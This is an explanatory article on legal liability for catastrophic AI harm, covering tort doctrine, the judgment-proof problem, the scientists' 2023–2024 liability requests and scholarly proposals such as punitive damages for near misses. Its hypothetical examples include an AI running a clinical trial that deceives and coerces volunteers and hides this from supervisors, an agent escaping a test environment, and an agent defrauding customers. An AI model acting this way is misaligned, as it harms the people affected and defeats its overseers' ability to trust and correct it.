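# Making AI developers liable for catastrophic harm: from the scientists' proposal to the laws and lawsuits of 2026

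## How liability law works and why catastrophes strain it

AI liability law determines who pays when an AI system causes harm. Much of it concerns ordinary harm, such as that caused by a chatbot's dangerous advice or a self-driving car crash. The debate over catastrophic harm, meaning mass casualties or very large damage, is newer and centres on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. In 2023 and 2024 a group of leading AI scientists asked governments to hold these companies legally liable for harms they could foresee and prevent. Since then, California's governor has vetoed a bill, the European Union has withdrawn a planned directive on AI liability, American states have passed their own laws, and the first lawsuits have arisen over AI agents that broke into real computer systems. These proposals, laws and lawsuits all build on rules much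 older than AI or try to change them.

The most important of those rules belong to tort law, the part of civil law that lets an injured person make whoever caused the injury pay. American judges built most of it case by case, each state has its own version, and legislatures can change it by statute. It already covers AI developers. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people's bodies or property, even without a contract between them.

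### Negligence and the Hand formula

Someone who breaks that duty by failing to take reasonable care is liable for the harm that follows. This is negligence, which European lawyers call fault-based liability. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan writes that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law.

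A negligence claimant must prove duty, breach, factual cause, proximate cause and damage. A hypothetical case in the article by van der Merwe and colleagues shows what each involves. Researchers at an AI company test a new model by prompting it to write a computer worm. The worm gets out through a weakness in the test environment, spreads to millions of machines and destroys property around the world. Suppose a hospital loses its scanners and sues.

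Duty is easy to establish because the hospital's property was damaged and the company's work foreseeably put such property at risk. For breach, the hospital must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by running the test on a machine connected to the internet. Factual cause means that the loss would not have happened but for that failure, so the claim fails if the worm would also have escaped from a properly sealed system. Proximate cause limits liability to the kinds of harm that a reasonable person in the company's position would have anticipated, and it requires that no unforeseeable later event broke the chain of causation. Finally, the hospital must show damage, which means an actual loss of a kind the law compensates. It must persuade the court that each element is more likely than not.

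The best-known test for breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a Second Circuit case in which Judge Learned Hand had to divide the losses from an accident in New York harbour in January 1944. Two men from a tug had badly adjusted the mooring lines of a row of barges. Six barges broke adrift, and one, the *Anna C*, struck a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole near the barge's bottom. The *Anna C* dumped her cargo of flour and sank. Her owner's attendant had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier and had no excuse for his absence.

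Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away, the gravity of the injury if she did, and the burden of adequate precautions. He put this in algebra. With B for the burden, P for the probability and L for the loss, a defendant who omits a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

When a precaution lowers a risk without removing it, P is the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability of harm. Under the formula, whether a precaution is required always depends partly on its burden. An attendant has to go ashore sometimes, and "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". But wartime traffic was constantly moving barges in and out, so keeping someone aboard during working hours was worth the trouble.

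The judgment also illustrates factual cause. Nobody would have listened to the attendant's protests about the mooring lines, so his absence did not cause the collision, and the owner could recover that part of the loss in full. But if he had been aboard, he would have found the leak, and two nearby tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

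Judges and juries seldom do this calculation explicitly. They look at expert evidence, at what others in the industry do, and at whether the defendant broke a statute meant to prevent that kind of harm. Breaking such a statute often counts as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Hand himself left open whether an attendant had to be aboard at night, and thought the harbour's custom might decide it.

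### Strict liability and defective products

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The claimant must still prove causation and damage, but not breach. American courts apply this rule mainly to abnormally dangerous activities. The textbook examples are using explosives and keeping wild animals. To decide whether an activity qualifies, courts consider how large its risks are, how far reasonable care can reduce them, how valuable the activity is to society and how common it is in the community.

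Training frontier AI could conceivably qualify. Only a handful of firms do it, and the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), argues that courts should treat the creation of powerful systems that nobody understands like blasting with dynamite. But courts are slow to add activities to the list, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, and they usually decline to apply the rule to the maker of a dangerous object after it has passed to someone else.

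Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School did much to develop the economic comparison of strict liability and negligence, which he summarised in an encyclopedia entry, *liability for accidents* (2008). Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h the harm. The best level of spending for society, x\*, minimises the total x + p(x)h. Under strict liability the company bears both parts of the total, so it chooses x\* out of self-interest. Under negligence, if the court demands exactly x\*, the company also chooses x\*, because spending that much frees it from paying for the harm. The court has a harder job under negligence because it must work out the right level of care and find out what the company actually did, whereas under strict liability it need only observe the harm.

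The rules lead to different amounts of risky activity. It is best for society if a company stops when the benefit of one more round of the activity equals x\* + p(x\*)h, the cost of care plus the remaining expected harm. Under negligence, a careful company pays only x\* each time, so it continues past that point. The excess grows with the expected harm, so it is a bigger concern for dangerous technologies than for safe ones. Weil gives the example of a road accident, after which a court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth making in so large a car. Weil expects that courts similarly will not examine the decision to train and deploy a poorly understood AI system. Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that releasing a model despite a substantial remaining risk can itself count as a lack of care. This disagreement matters because whether to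 release a model may be the most serious decision a developer makes.

Strict liability can suppress useful work when a general-purpose technology benefits many people who never pay its maker, because the maker pays for all of the harm but collects only part of the benefit. Ramakrishnan quotes an English judge who said in an 1880 case about a dangerous machine that if the profits of using it will not cover the damage, "it is mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed". That argument is persuasive when most of the benefit goes to the user, but much less so for a model that helps doctors diagnose patients, who share the benefit.

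Product liability, the liability of a maker or seller for harm from a defective product, lies between the two. Its strictest branch covers manufacturing defects, which are flaws in a single item, such as one badly made bottle. Copies of an AI model do not differ in that way, so claims against developers mostly concern design and warnings. A design defect affects every item in the product line. Some courts test for one by comparing the product's safety with what an ordinary consumer would expect. Others weigh the design's risks against its usefulness and the cost of a safer alternative, a test close to the Hand formula. In a failure-to-warn case, the claimant must show that the maker left out a reasonable warning or instruction about a foreseeable risk, and that including it would have prevented the injury. Warnings offer little protection against catastrophe, because the person who reads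 the warning may be the attacker and the victims never used the product.

Whether an AI model is a "product" remains unsettled. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found that American courts had usually not treated software as a product unless it came inside a physical object, and by 2026, in Ramakrishnan's reading, no state court had clearly resolved the question for AI models. Even if courts decided that models are products, product liability would leave gaps because it applies to commercial sale and distribution. It would not cover a model that does damage while the developer is using it internally, a stolen model, or many of the models that developers give away for anyone to download.

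### Damages, penalties and regulation

When a tort claim succeeds, the defendant pays the victim money, called damages. Compensatory damages aim to put the victim back where they would have been without the injury, and courts may add punitive damages for especially bad conduct. A civil penalty goes to the state. A public authority such as an attorney general typically seeks it for the breach of a statute, whether or not anyone was hurt, and the statute usually sets the amount. A company can therefore be penalized before a disaster happens, but the penalty may be far smaller than the harm at stake, and it does not compensate victims. Injured people can sue under the statute themselves if it contains a private right of action.

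Both apply after the event, or at least after the offence. Regulation applies earlier, by setting requirements that companies must meet before they may train or release a system. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) names four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might avoid being sued, and how much each approach costs to run.

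For frontier AI, some of these factors favour liability and others favour regulation. Developers know far more about their models than any official does, which favours liability because it leaves the choice of precautions to them. Administrative cost also favours liability in principle, because courts get involved only when harm occurs. But litigation is expensive, and Shavell cites estimates of a dollar or more in legal and other costs for every dollar that reaches a victim. The risks that a developer could not pay for the harm or would escape suit favour regulation, and they matter more as the possible harm grows. Shavell concluded in a later formal treatment, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), that neither tool is always better and that using them together is generally best.

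Safety rules and liability already interact. Breaking a safety rule helps a claimant prove negligence, while obeying it is normally only evidence of reasonable care. A legislature can also create a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that such protection would weaken the incentive to do better than the rule requires while safety methods are still immature. It is uncertain how well any of these measures would work against a catastrophe. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) start from that uncertainty in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND in which they asked 24 American experts which approaches were most promising.

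### The judgment-proof problem

The threat of damages deters a defendant only if it has something to lose. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full what a court orders. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) showed that, when making decisions about safety, a company treats any liability above its assets as if it were equal to its assets. The paper gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses, because the most it can lose is $100 million.

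The same logic applies to a much larger firm. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a new model with a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and a $300 million precaution would halve that chance. Society's expected loss would fall from $1 billion to $500 million. Under the Hand formula, the developer should take the precaution, because its cost (B) is less than the $500 million reduction in expected harm (P × L). But the developer can lose no more than the $100 billion it is worth, so the precaution would reduce its own expected loss by only $50 million.

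| | Expected loss without the precaution | Expected loss with it | Saving, before the $300 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| Developer under strict liability | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Developer under negligence | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |

Under strict liability, the precaution cuts the developer's chance of losing its $100 billion from 0.1% to 0.05%, an expected saving of $50 million. Under negligence, it saves the developer $100 million, because a company that has taken reasonable care owes nothing even if the disaster happens. Both savings are far below the precaution's $300 million cost, so a developer that looks only at its finances declines it under either rule.

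On these figures, a developer would take the precaution under negligence if it were worth more than $300 billion, but under strict liability only if it were worth more than $600 billion. Between those sums, only negligence protects the public. Shavell proved this pattern in general form and credited the underlying point, that negligence gives a stronger incentive, to a 1983 article by J. S. Summers.

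The ranking does not always hold. Shavell assumed that care takes effort instead of money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later paper, finds that strict liability can produce more care when care costs money, because money spent on safety is no longer there for victims to seize. In the example above, the effect is only about $150,000 because $300 million is such a small part of the developer's wealth.

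Ramakrishnan argues that the judgment-proof problem is a reason to use negligence for frontier AI. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer can release its model cautiously or more profitably. Either release carries a 1% risk of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion after the cautious release and $5 trillion after the profitable one. If the developer has less than $1 trillion, strict liability gives it no reason to prefer caution, because a disaster would bankrupt it either way. Under negligence, a jury may find the developer not liable if it chose the cautious release.

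That incentive can be too weak. In another of Ramakrishnan's illustrations, a developer worth $5 billion faces a possible harm of $200 billion. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1% risk; an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves 0.5%; a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves 0.1%. Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme, at a total expected cost to itself of $60 million ($10 million plus a 1% chance of losing its $5 billion). Under negligence, if courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer chooses that instead, because spending $50 million then protects it completely from liability. But society should want the comprehensive programme, and if courts required it, the developer would find it cheaper to stay with the basic programme and risk bankruptcy.

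All of this also assumes that companies estimate their risks correctly. Van der Merwe and colleagues point to a version of the winner's curse, in which the firms most willing to release powerful models will tend to be those that judge their own models safest, whether or not they are right. Shavell listed several partial remedies, including compulsory insurance, minimum asset requirements, liability for parent companies, direct safety regulation and criminal law.

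### Causes, proof and losses beyond the law's reach

Even a solvent developer may escape liability, because in many of the feared scenarios someone else commits the final act, such as a criminal who uses a model to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Courts now tend to hold that a third party's misuse breaks the chain of causation only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. AI companies have publicly acknowledged the danger of misuse, which makes it harder for them to argue that they could not. Foreseeability is open to interpretation, however, and some courts have shielded gun makers from liability for easily predictable crimes. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ over AI as they have over guns.

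Holding developers responsible for every misuse would not make sense either. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to empty someone's cryptocurrency wallet. The lessons were a factual cause of the theft, but few people would want the developer to pay for it. Some victims never get to argue that a developer is liable, because they do not find out that an AI system was involved.

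Breach is also hard to prove because the company holds the evidence. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) says many AI laboratories disclose too little about their safety measures, testing and governance for outsiders to check safety claims or establish liability after harm, and it proposes systematic safety documentation to fix this. Negligence law can make the problem worse by discouraging companies from investigating dangers, since a written record of what they find may become the claimant's best evidence. However, the need to show fault also gives claimants' lawyers a reason to seek out internal documents. In other industries this has helped to expose dangerous products, though the search begins only after someone has been hurt.

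Even with the documents, a court needs a standard for judging the developer's conduct. Courts usually look to industry practice, but in frontier AI that practice is new and changes quickly, and the experts who could explain it often have close ties to the companies concerned. Weil adds that the best available methods may not be good enough, in which case a developer could follow all of them, cause a disaster and owe nothing. Judgments would clarify the standard over time, but most viable claims settle before judgment, and the rest can take years or decades.

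Liability law breaks down in the largest catastrophes. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and a lesser catastrophe might still leave no working courts. In Weil's example of a million deaths, the courts might still function, but the developer would be bankrupt and its insurance exhausted. Judges have also sometimes limited liability because it was "enormous" or "indeterminate", so a defendant who could pay might not have to.

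Some losses fall outside tort law whatever their size. American courts compensate for bodily injury and property damage, but recognise a duty to avoid purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan observes that if a developer's carelessness causes an AI sales agent to malfunction and defraud a customer, existing negligence law gives the customer no claim against the developer. A large cyberattack would cause many purely financial losses, since a factory idled by a power grid failure has usually suffered no physical damage. Tort law offers even less remedy for harm to public life. Weil notes that if AI systems interfered in an election, no one would be entitled to bring a tort suit.

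## What the scientists asked for, 2023–2024

On 24 October 2023, a week before an international summit on AI safety in Britain, Bengio, Hinton and 22 other researchers published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a short statement on the dangers of advanced AI. In its only sentence on liability, they wanted regulators to hold "frontier AI developers and owners legally accountable" for harms from their models that could be "reasonably foreseen and prevented". A longer, revised request appeared in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024.

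### The authors and their other demands

Most of the authors were computer scientists. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao had each won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Hinton had resigned from Google that May to speak more freely about the risks, according to BetaKit's *Hinton, Bengio, among 24 expert signatories with policy-focused AI recommendations* (2023). The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel laureate, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also signed.

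The leading legal scholar among them was Gillian Hadfield, director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society in Toronto (The Guardian, *Reckless use of AI will put society and lives at risk*, 2023). She had already proposed a national registry of large AI models. Three others worked on governance: Lan Xue at Tsinghua University, Qiqi Gao at the East China University of Political Science and Law, and Ashwin Acharya at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. When the preprint appeared on an online forum, a co-author stressed that it united Western and Chinese academics "with no participation from industry". None of the big AI laboratories took part, but co-author Shai Shalev-Shwartz was also chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems.

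Liability was a minor item in the preprint. Its most prominent demand was that large technology companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The authors also wanted governments to register frontier models, protect whistleblowers, collect incident reports and inspect models before release. They wanted governments to be ready to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable future systems.

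In *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say* (2023), Reuters quoted the scientists' call for governments to "mandate that companies are legally liable". Some companies had complained that regulation would bring them disproportionate liability risks. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, one of the scientists, replied that sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies.

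Liability became more prominent in 2024, when Jan Brauner, one of the preprint's two lead authors, made it one of five key recommendations in *How Do We Manage the Risks from Advanced AI Systems*, an article for the magazine *Science in Parliament*.

### How the wording changed

Between October 2023 and autumn 2024, the scientists extended their request to unpredictable systems and also asked that developers be required to show that their systems are safe.

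| Version | Harms for which developers and owners should answer | Duty to show safety |
|---|---|---|
| First preprint, October 2023 | Those they could reasonably foresee and prevent | None |
| Revised preprint | The same | Companies must show that their plans keep risks below an acceptable level |
| *Science*, May 2024 | The same, including "harms that foreseeably arise from deploying powerful AI systems whose behavior they cannot predict" | Developers carry the burden of proof |
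| Brauner, autumn 2024 | The same, including harms from deploying highly capable systems without reliably predictable behaviour | Developers carry the burden of proof |

The original formula is close to negligence. "Reasonably foreseen" matches the limit that proximate cause places on liability, and "reasonably prevented" matches breach and factual cause. A developer that took every reasonable precaution would owe nothing, because it could not reasonably have prevented the remaining harm.

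American negligence law already goes about this far, as van der Merwe and colleagues explain. The scientists seem to have recognised this, since in *Science* they asked regulators to clarify responsibilities under existing liability law. In the United States, regulators could not do that alone, because courts and legislatures make tort law.

The formula might still be stricter than the standard courts apply to developers. In Weil's reading, courts require only well-established precautions, but a developer can sometimes reasonably prevent a harm with a method its industry has not yet adopted.

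The clause about unpredictable systems goes further. Suppose a developer releases an AI agent that manages computer networks, knowing from tests that the agent sometimes does things nobody can explain. The agent finds an unknown flaw in a payment system and shuts the system down. In an ordinary negligence case, the developer would argue that no reasonable company could have anticipated this. Under the *Science* wording, a claimant could answer that the developer knew it could not predict the agent's behavior and released it anyway. The developer would only have needed to foresee that such an agent might do some kind of serious damage, and it could have prevented the damage by not releasing the agent.

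The more systems count as unpredictable, the closer this comes to strict liability. The scientists thought unpredictability was a general problem. They wrote in the preprint that unforeseen abilities emerge as developers scale up their systems, and that developers could test large models only by trial and error. If no developer can predict what its frontier models will do, every developer would be liable for nearly all the harm that follows deployment, however carefully it had tested.

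Two words in the *Science* version count against that reading. "Including" makes these harms a subset of those that developers could reasonably foresee and prevent, and "foreseeably" repeats the limit. A developer might therefore escape liability if it had good evidence that its system could do no serious damage, even when it behaved unexpectedly. Brauner's version does not repeat the limit, which brings it closer to strict liability, but Brauner was summarising the paper for general readers and may not have intended a change. On either reading, the clause makes the decision to release a model part of the case against the developer. Weil doubts that ordinary negligence law would do so.

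### What the authors left open

In a policy statement of a few pages, the scientists left most of the legal design to others. They did not say who could sue. "Legally accountable" could mean that victims can recover damages, that an attorney general can seek civil penalties, or both.

The scientists also did not say which harms developers should be liable for. Elsewhere in the preprint, they warned of mass deaths, large-scale cybercrime, social manipulation and growing injustice. Existing tort law covers the deaths but much less of the rest, so a legislature that wanted developers to pay for all of these would have to create new rights to sue.

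The scientists proposed neither a cap on damages nor compulsory insurance, so their request does not solve the judgment-proof problem, in which a defendant cannot pay the damages it owes. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) illustrates the problem with an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, far more than any AI company could pay.

The scientists also did not say whether a developer should pay when third parties misuse its AI, though they expected criminals and terrorists to do so. Under their formula, the answer would depend on whether the developer could have foreseen and prevented the misuse. Both questions are harder for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer can easily foresee that someone will remove a published model's safeguards, but can do almost nothing about it after publication. It is also unclear who the "owner"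 of a downloaded copy would be.

Harm during testing falls partly outside the *Science* wording. "Harms from their models" is broad enough to cover an accident in a laboratory, but the clause on unpredictable systems applies only to "deploying" them. If an agent escapes from a test, the victim might have to rely on the narrower, negligence-like half of the wording, or persuade a court that running a model inside the company counts as deploying it. In October 2025, Bengio (2025) announced an opinion article in *TIME*, written with Charlotte Stix, about the dangers of AI systems that companies use internally. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents with AI agents had intensified a debate over who is responsible for harm during testing and before commercial release.

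### Why they paired liability with proof of safety

The scientists did not trust liability or government testing to work alone. Current tests can easily miss dangers, and the scientists doubted that governments could quickly acquire the expertise to assess frontier models. If officials had to prove a model dangerous before they could stop it, many dangerous models would go ahead. The scientists therefore wanted to put the burden of proof on developers, who would each submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system's risks stay within acceptable limits. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and military software already do this.

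A safety case can prevent a release, which matters most for disasters where liability would work worst because the developer could not pay or no court would be left to hear the claim. It also does not require a victim to discover that an AI system caused the harm. But it does not compensate victims, and its value depends on how well its writers identify hazards and how well officials check it. Liability can compensate victims when a reviewer has missed something, and it gives a developer a financial reason to keep looking for dangers after approval.

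The combination also eases Ramakrishnan's worry that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating risks, because they would have to investigate anyway to produce the compulsory safety case. The resulting documents could also help claimants. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration observes in *Liability Rules and Standards* that audits and disclosures can make it easier to bring cases, and that developers can benefit from knowing more clearly which practices they could defend in court.

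Under this proposal, developers would bear the burden of proof before a regulator. The scientists did not ask courts to reverse the burden in lawsuits, so an injured person would still have to prove fault and causation. At one point in *Science*, they did link the burden of proof to liability, writing that governments should hold developers liable if their safety claims later turn out to be false. Taken literally, this would make a developer liable for a false claim even if its safety case had been careful and honest. They did not discuss whether a regulator's approval should instead protect the developer.

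### Other calls for liability

Several organisations made similar requests in 2023, some of them much more specific. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the largest AI experiments, published its recommendations in April. *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) asked for strict liability, at a minimum, for developers of general-purpose AI and of systems likely to perform critical functions, covering harm to individuals, property, communities and society. It also proposed joint and several liability where the developer had explicitly or implicitly authorised the deployment, so that a victim could recover the full amount from either the developer or the company that deployed the system.

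This proposal settled some points that the scientists left open six months later, including the standard of liability and the position of deployers. But it was not entirely consistent, because the same passage says that liability should impose a cost for "failing to exercise necessary diligence", which describes negligence. In a November position paper on AI liability, the Future of Life Institute (2023) again argued that safe AI requires a strong liability framework.

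In June, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published the one-page *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, which the preprint cites. The document put legal liability first among three measures that could address both present harms, such as algorithmic bias, and future catastrophes. It quoted a warning from the AI Now Institute, a research group concerned mainly with present harms, that developers should not be able to escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer. Such disclaimers would leave smaller companies further down the supply chain responsible for risks they cannot control.

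Mackenzie Arnold of the Legal Priorities Project made the most targeted request, in a statement to a US Senate forum. Arnold recommended strict liability for AI developers and some deployers when their systems contribute to attacks on critical infrastructure or to harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Arnold also asked Congress to consider strict liability for malicious use of stolen models. Developers would then be liable for some of the worst misuse even if they had not been negligent, while ordinary negligence law would still apply to other cases.

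The scientists' proposal was more cautious than these. Its vague wording may have helped 24 authors from several countries and disciplines agree, but it also let supporters of quite different laws claim the scientists' backing.

### Bengio and compulsory insurance

Some co-authors, including Bengio and Hinton, supported California's SB 1047 in 2024. On 6 November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, under the headline "Force AI firms to buy nuclear-style insurance, says Yoshua Bengio", that Bengio had urged governments to require technology companies to cover catastrophic outcomes. In a post linking to the article, Bengio was more tentative, calling liability insurance a potentially excellent market-based incentive and "an option worth considering". The same day, he told a London audience that governments should require more transparency about how developers manage risk and give companies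 incentives to take it seriously (Hersey, 2025, *Govt action on AI risks is humanity's most important project, Bengio says*).

Compulsory insurance would fill one of the largest gaps in the 2024 request. It would guarantee victims some money, and an insurer could charge a careless developer more. But insurance covers losses only up to a limit, and the nuclear comparison leaves the terms of liability open. Nuclear operators in many countries are strictly liable, often with a cap on what they owe, and Bengio's post did not say whether AI developers should have the same terms.

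### A checklist for later laws and cases

A law would meet the 2024 request in full if it did five things:

- made developers and owners of frontier models legally accountable for the harm those models cause;
- covered harm that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented;
- covered foreseeable harm from deploying powerful systems that they cannot predict;
- required them to show that risks are acceptable, without waiting for someone else to prove danger;
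- held them liable if their safety claims proved false.

Its reach in a catastrophe would also depend on the points that the scientists left open:

- Can victims sue, or only public authorities?
- Which losses count?
- Is there a cap on damages, or a requirement to carry insurance?
- Does the developer answer for misuse by others, including misuse of open-weight models?
- Does the rule apply during testing, before release?

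## Legal scholars turn the request into rules, 2024–2025

Gabriel Weil had already drafted rules on several of the points the scientists left open. A specialist in climate law who began working on AI in 2023, he released *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in January 2024, four months before the scientists' article appeared in *Science*. The paper proposed strict liability for developing the most dangerous systems, compulsory insurance, and an unusual form of punitive damages that would make developers pay for catastrophes they had risked but not caused. He was still proposing all three in February 2026, according to Harvard Law School's notice for a talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

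### What existing law already does

American law already gives developers some reason to be careful. In RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a primer for developers and policymakers, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey concluded that companies face significant liability if they take too few precautions when they build, test, store or release advanced models, and that falling behind the industry's leading safety practices increases their exposure. They were less sure what courts would do when third parties misuse a model. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that tort law applies unless a statute overrides it, and that no American statute protects software as such.

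Courts look at what others in the industry do, so safety advocates can raise the legal standard without a new law. Once several developers adopt a better test, a competitor that omits it becomes easier to sue. Government guidance has a similar effect. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil said that ignoring even voluntary standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, would be evidence of negligence.

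However, the pressure applies only to established precautions. Weil wants developers to look for better ones and to delay a release by six months if the tools for checking a system are not ready.

### Strict liability and its critics

Weil would therefore have courts treat some AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, so that victims would not have to prove fault. The rule would cover training and deploying systems with unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable goals, so it is similar to the clause on unpredictable systems that the scientists added in *Science*. A judge, not a jury, would decide whether a particular activity qualified. Weil thinks courts have the power to adopt this rule but doubts that they will, because it would require an understanding of AI risk that nobody has yet persuaded them to accept.

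Weil's proposal also covers supply chains, such as when one company trains a model, another adapts it to a specialised task, and a third sells it. Strict liability would apply to each company whose own step was abnormally dangerous, and negligence law would apply to the rest. In most states the victim could collect the full amount from any liable company, which could then recover a share from the others.

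Courts would also have to define foreseeable harm broadly, since a developer can foresee that a misaligned system (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend) might hurt someone, but can hardly foresee exactly how. Legislatures would have to change the law on deaths. In almost every state, a dead person's estate can claim for medical bills, lost wages and suffering before death, and relatives can claim for their own losses, but nobody can claim for the value of the life to the person who lost it. Taken literally, these rules would set damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero. Weil suggests adding damages for the lost life itself, at something like the figure American regulators use, about $10 million per life.

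Ramakrishnan makes the fullest scholarly case against strict liability, arguing that a general rule would cover far too much. If a model made it much faster to send emails and a criminal used it to spread malicious software, the developer would owe money to everyone the criminal reached as a result. If a university carelessly adapted a model for diagnosing rare diseases, the original developer would pay for the misdiagnoses. Ramakrishnan adds that the developer of a general-purpose model would struggle to foresee the risks or insure against them because the model has so many possible uses.

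Weil's rule is narrower, and Ramakrishnan considers a version limited to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. One difficulty is deciding which capabilities qualify. A model that can attack a power grid by itself might qualify, but it is less clear whether one that finds flaws in sophisticated code should, or one that finds flaws only in simple code. These abilities differ mainly in how much harm they are likely to cause, which negligence law already takes into account.

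Another difficulty is that under the Third Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, an activity in common use cannot count as abnormally dangerous. If dozens of companies learn to build models that can carry out major cyberattacks, courts may decide that building them is now common and therefore not abnormally dangerous. A legislature could still impose strict liability by statute.

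Ramakrishnan's objection about open-weight models would apply even then. Suppose a developer publishes a model that is very good at finding security flaws. Some criminals use it to break into networks, but defenders use it to repair many more. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the attacks and gets no credit for those the model prevented. Under negligence, a court can ask whether publishing the model was justified overall.

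Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, answers that governments should reward public benefits with grants, tax credits and prizes, instead of letting developers impose risks on others without paying for them. Ramakrishnan replies that subsidies would not affect the relevant decisions. Even a heavily subsidised company would train its model to refuse a request for code that might be misused, because providing the code could lead to a lawsuit but would not change the subsidy. Vaccines are a warning, since liability probably drove some useful ones from the market.

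These arguments are strongest against a broad rule. A statute limited to mass-casualty weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure, as Mackenzie Arnold recommended in 2023, would not affect medical advice or ordinary programming. It would still discourage the release of some models that help defenders, so a legislature would have to decide whether to accept that loss.

Ramakrishnan would instead make negligence easier to prove. If a model clearly malfunctions, or does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. A judge might even require the developer to prove that it took reasonable care. Developers would also owe compensation for some purely financial and emotional harm. Ramakrishnan is well placed to promote these ideas. According to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for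 Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan and Mark Geistfeld of New York University are the reporters, or lead drafters, of a project on the subject at the American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Strict liability does not solve the judgment-proof problem, and neither does making negligence easier to prove. Weil proposes making the developer pay earlier, when its system causes a smaller accident in a way that suggests the result could have been far worse.

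Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm. When they sue, the jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk was $2 billion, so Weil would award each injured participant $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

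Weil sets out the general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. The punitive damages for one claimant, S, are

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA).

N is the expected harm from disasters too large for anyone to collect damages. CP is the claimant's own compensatory damages, and CT is the total expected harm that courts could compensate. The fraction CP / CT therefore divides the punitive damages among claimants in proportion to the harm the system caused each of them.

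The last fraction adjusts for how closely each injury is related to the catastrophic risk. EP measures how far precautions against the claimant's injury would also reduce that risk, and EA is the average for all the compensable injuries. EP is 1 if halving the expected injury also halves the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if it reduces that risk by only 10%. If a system does equal amounts of harm through deception, with an EP of 1, and through simple arithmetic errors, with an EP of 0.2, the average is 0.6. The victims of deception would then receive five-sixths of the punitive damages, so the developer would gain more by preventing deception than by correcting arithmetic.

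The following example shows an ambiguity in CT. Suppose releasing a system creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of $10 trillion in uncollectable harm, so N is $100 million. The release also creates a 1 in 100 chance of an accident that would do $50 million in compensable damage. The accident happens, and every victim's injury is equally related to the catastrophic risk.

Weil defines CT as expected harm, which before the release was 1% of $50 million, or $500,000. The victims' actual damages are 100 times that, so together they receive 100 times N, or $10 billion. But Weil also writes that a court could estimate CT from the harm the system has actually done, which is $50 million. The victims would then receive N, or $100 million, in total. The clinical trial example uses this second method.

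Only the larger award achieves Weil's stated aim that developers expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. A 1% chance of paying $10 billion is an expected payment of $100 million, which equals the expected catastrophic harm the developer imposed on others. A 1% chance of paying $100 million is an expected payment of only $1 million, so the smaller award would be enough only if the accident were certain to happen.

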